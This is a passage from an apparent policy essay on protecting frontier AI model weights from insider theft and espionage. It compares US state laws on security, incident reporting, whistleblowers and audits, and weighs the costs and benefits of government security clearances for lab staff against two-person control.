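| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Probably indirectly, on a similar model | The state's general whistleblower law applies | Yearly, from 2028 |

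California's law comes closest to addressing privileged staff. It requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised copying or changes by "internal or external parties". Each developer chooses its own controls but must then comply with its own framework. This gives voluntary promises legal force, but it also gives developers a reason to keep them vague. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a goal in that policy is not automatically enforceable.

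The law's reporting rule would miss most espionage. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but a theft of weights qualifies only if it results in death or injury. A spy who copied a model for a foreign service to run in secret might cause neither for years. New York allows only 72 hours for reports and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, but developers can't report a theft they haven't noticed.

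California's whistleblower protection is better suited to the problem. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, many of whom work in or near the security function. Large developers must give them an anonymous channel and pass their reports to officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Under a rule like that, a complaint about Peter Williams would not have gone to him.

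The audits in Illinois may matter most, because an auditor can compare what a developer has promised with what it does. Their value will depend largely on whether auditors check privileged accounts themselves or accept a list of them from the administrators.

### Should laboratory staff hold government clearances?

Some people want the government to vet AI developers' staff as it vets its own. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, argued that year in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that protecting the most advanced models from foreign states would require strict vetting and security clearances.

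The case for clearances is that the government can vet and monitor employees in ways a company cannot. Federal investigators can check foreign contacts and records held by other agencies, and lying to them is a crime. The government keeps checking people's records after clearing them, and it can require polygraphs, which most private employers legally cannot. A cleared employee can also receive classified warnings. If the FBI learns from a secret source that a foreign intelligence service has recruited someone at a developer, it needs a cleared person there whom it can tell.

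A clearance is poor evidence of loyalty years later. Ames, Hanssen, Montes and Laatsch all held clearances, as did 147 of the 209 people in Herbig's study when they began spying. These figures do not show that clearances fail, because nobody knows how many spies the process turned away or deterred. The DIA cleared Montes early because it was short of analysts, and an agency told to clear thousands of AI engineers quickly would be under similar pressure.

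Citizenship is a bigger practical obstacle. The government grants clearances almost exclusively to US citizens, and many of the best researchers at American developers are foreign. Some would leave if clearances were required, perhaps for countries the policy was meant to guard against. A smaller pool of candidates would also make it harder to divide sensitive duties, since two-person control needs two qualified people. And a company normally needs a government sponsor and work that involves classified information before its staff can be cleared, so it can't use clearances just as a vetting service.

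Clearances would also give officials a say over who works on frontier models. An administration could revoke the clearance of a researcher who had criticised it, and US courts seldom review the merits of such decisions. The researcher might never learn the reason, whereas the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed could at least argue their case in public. This should worry anyone who takes the risk of an AI-enabled coup seriously, since government officials are among those who might attempt one.

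A rough comparison suggests that clearances would have to be far better at spotting spies than they have been to reduce the risk of theft, on their own, as much as two-person control does. In the earlier example of 40 administrators, each with a 0.1% chance of being corrupt, the chance of having at least one corrupt administrator was 3.9%. If clearances halved each person's chance, the total would fall to about 2%. Two-person control cut the risk of theft to about 0.8% without excluding any foreigners, even with approvers who accepted one bad request in five. These numbers are invented, and all the risks would be higher if a state targeted the company.

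The arguments for clearances are strongest for a few insider-risk investigators, the administrators with the widest powers and the directors who oversee them. Foreign intelligence services would gain the most from recruiting these people, who also most need the FBI's warnings. Clearing only perhaps 50 of them would avoid most of the harm to research, although it would still exclude foreign citizens from those jobs. They would still need the same controls, because a cleared administrator can copy the weights as easily as an uncleared one.
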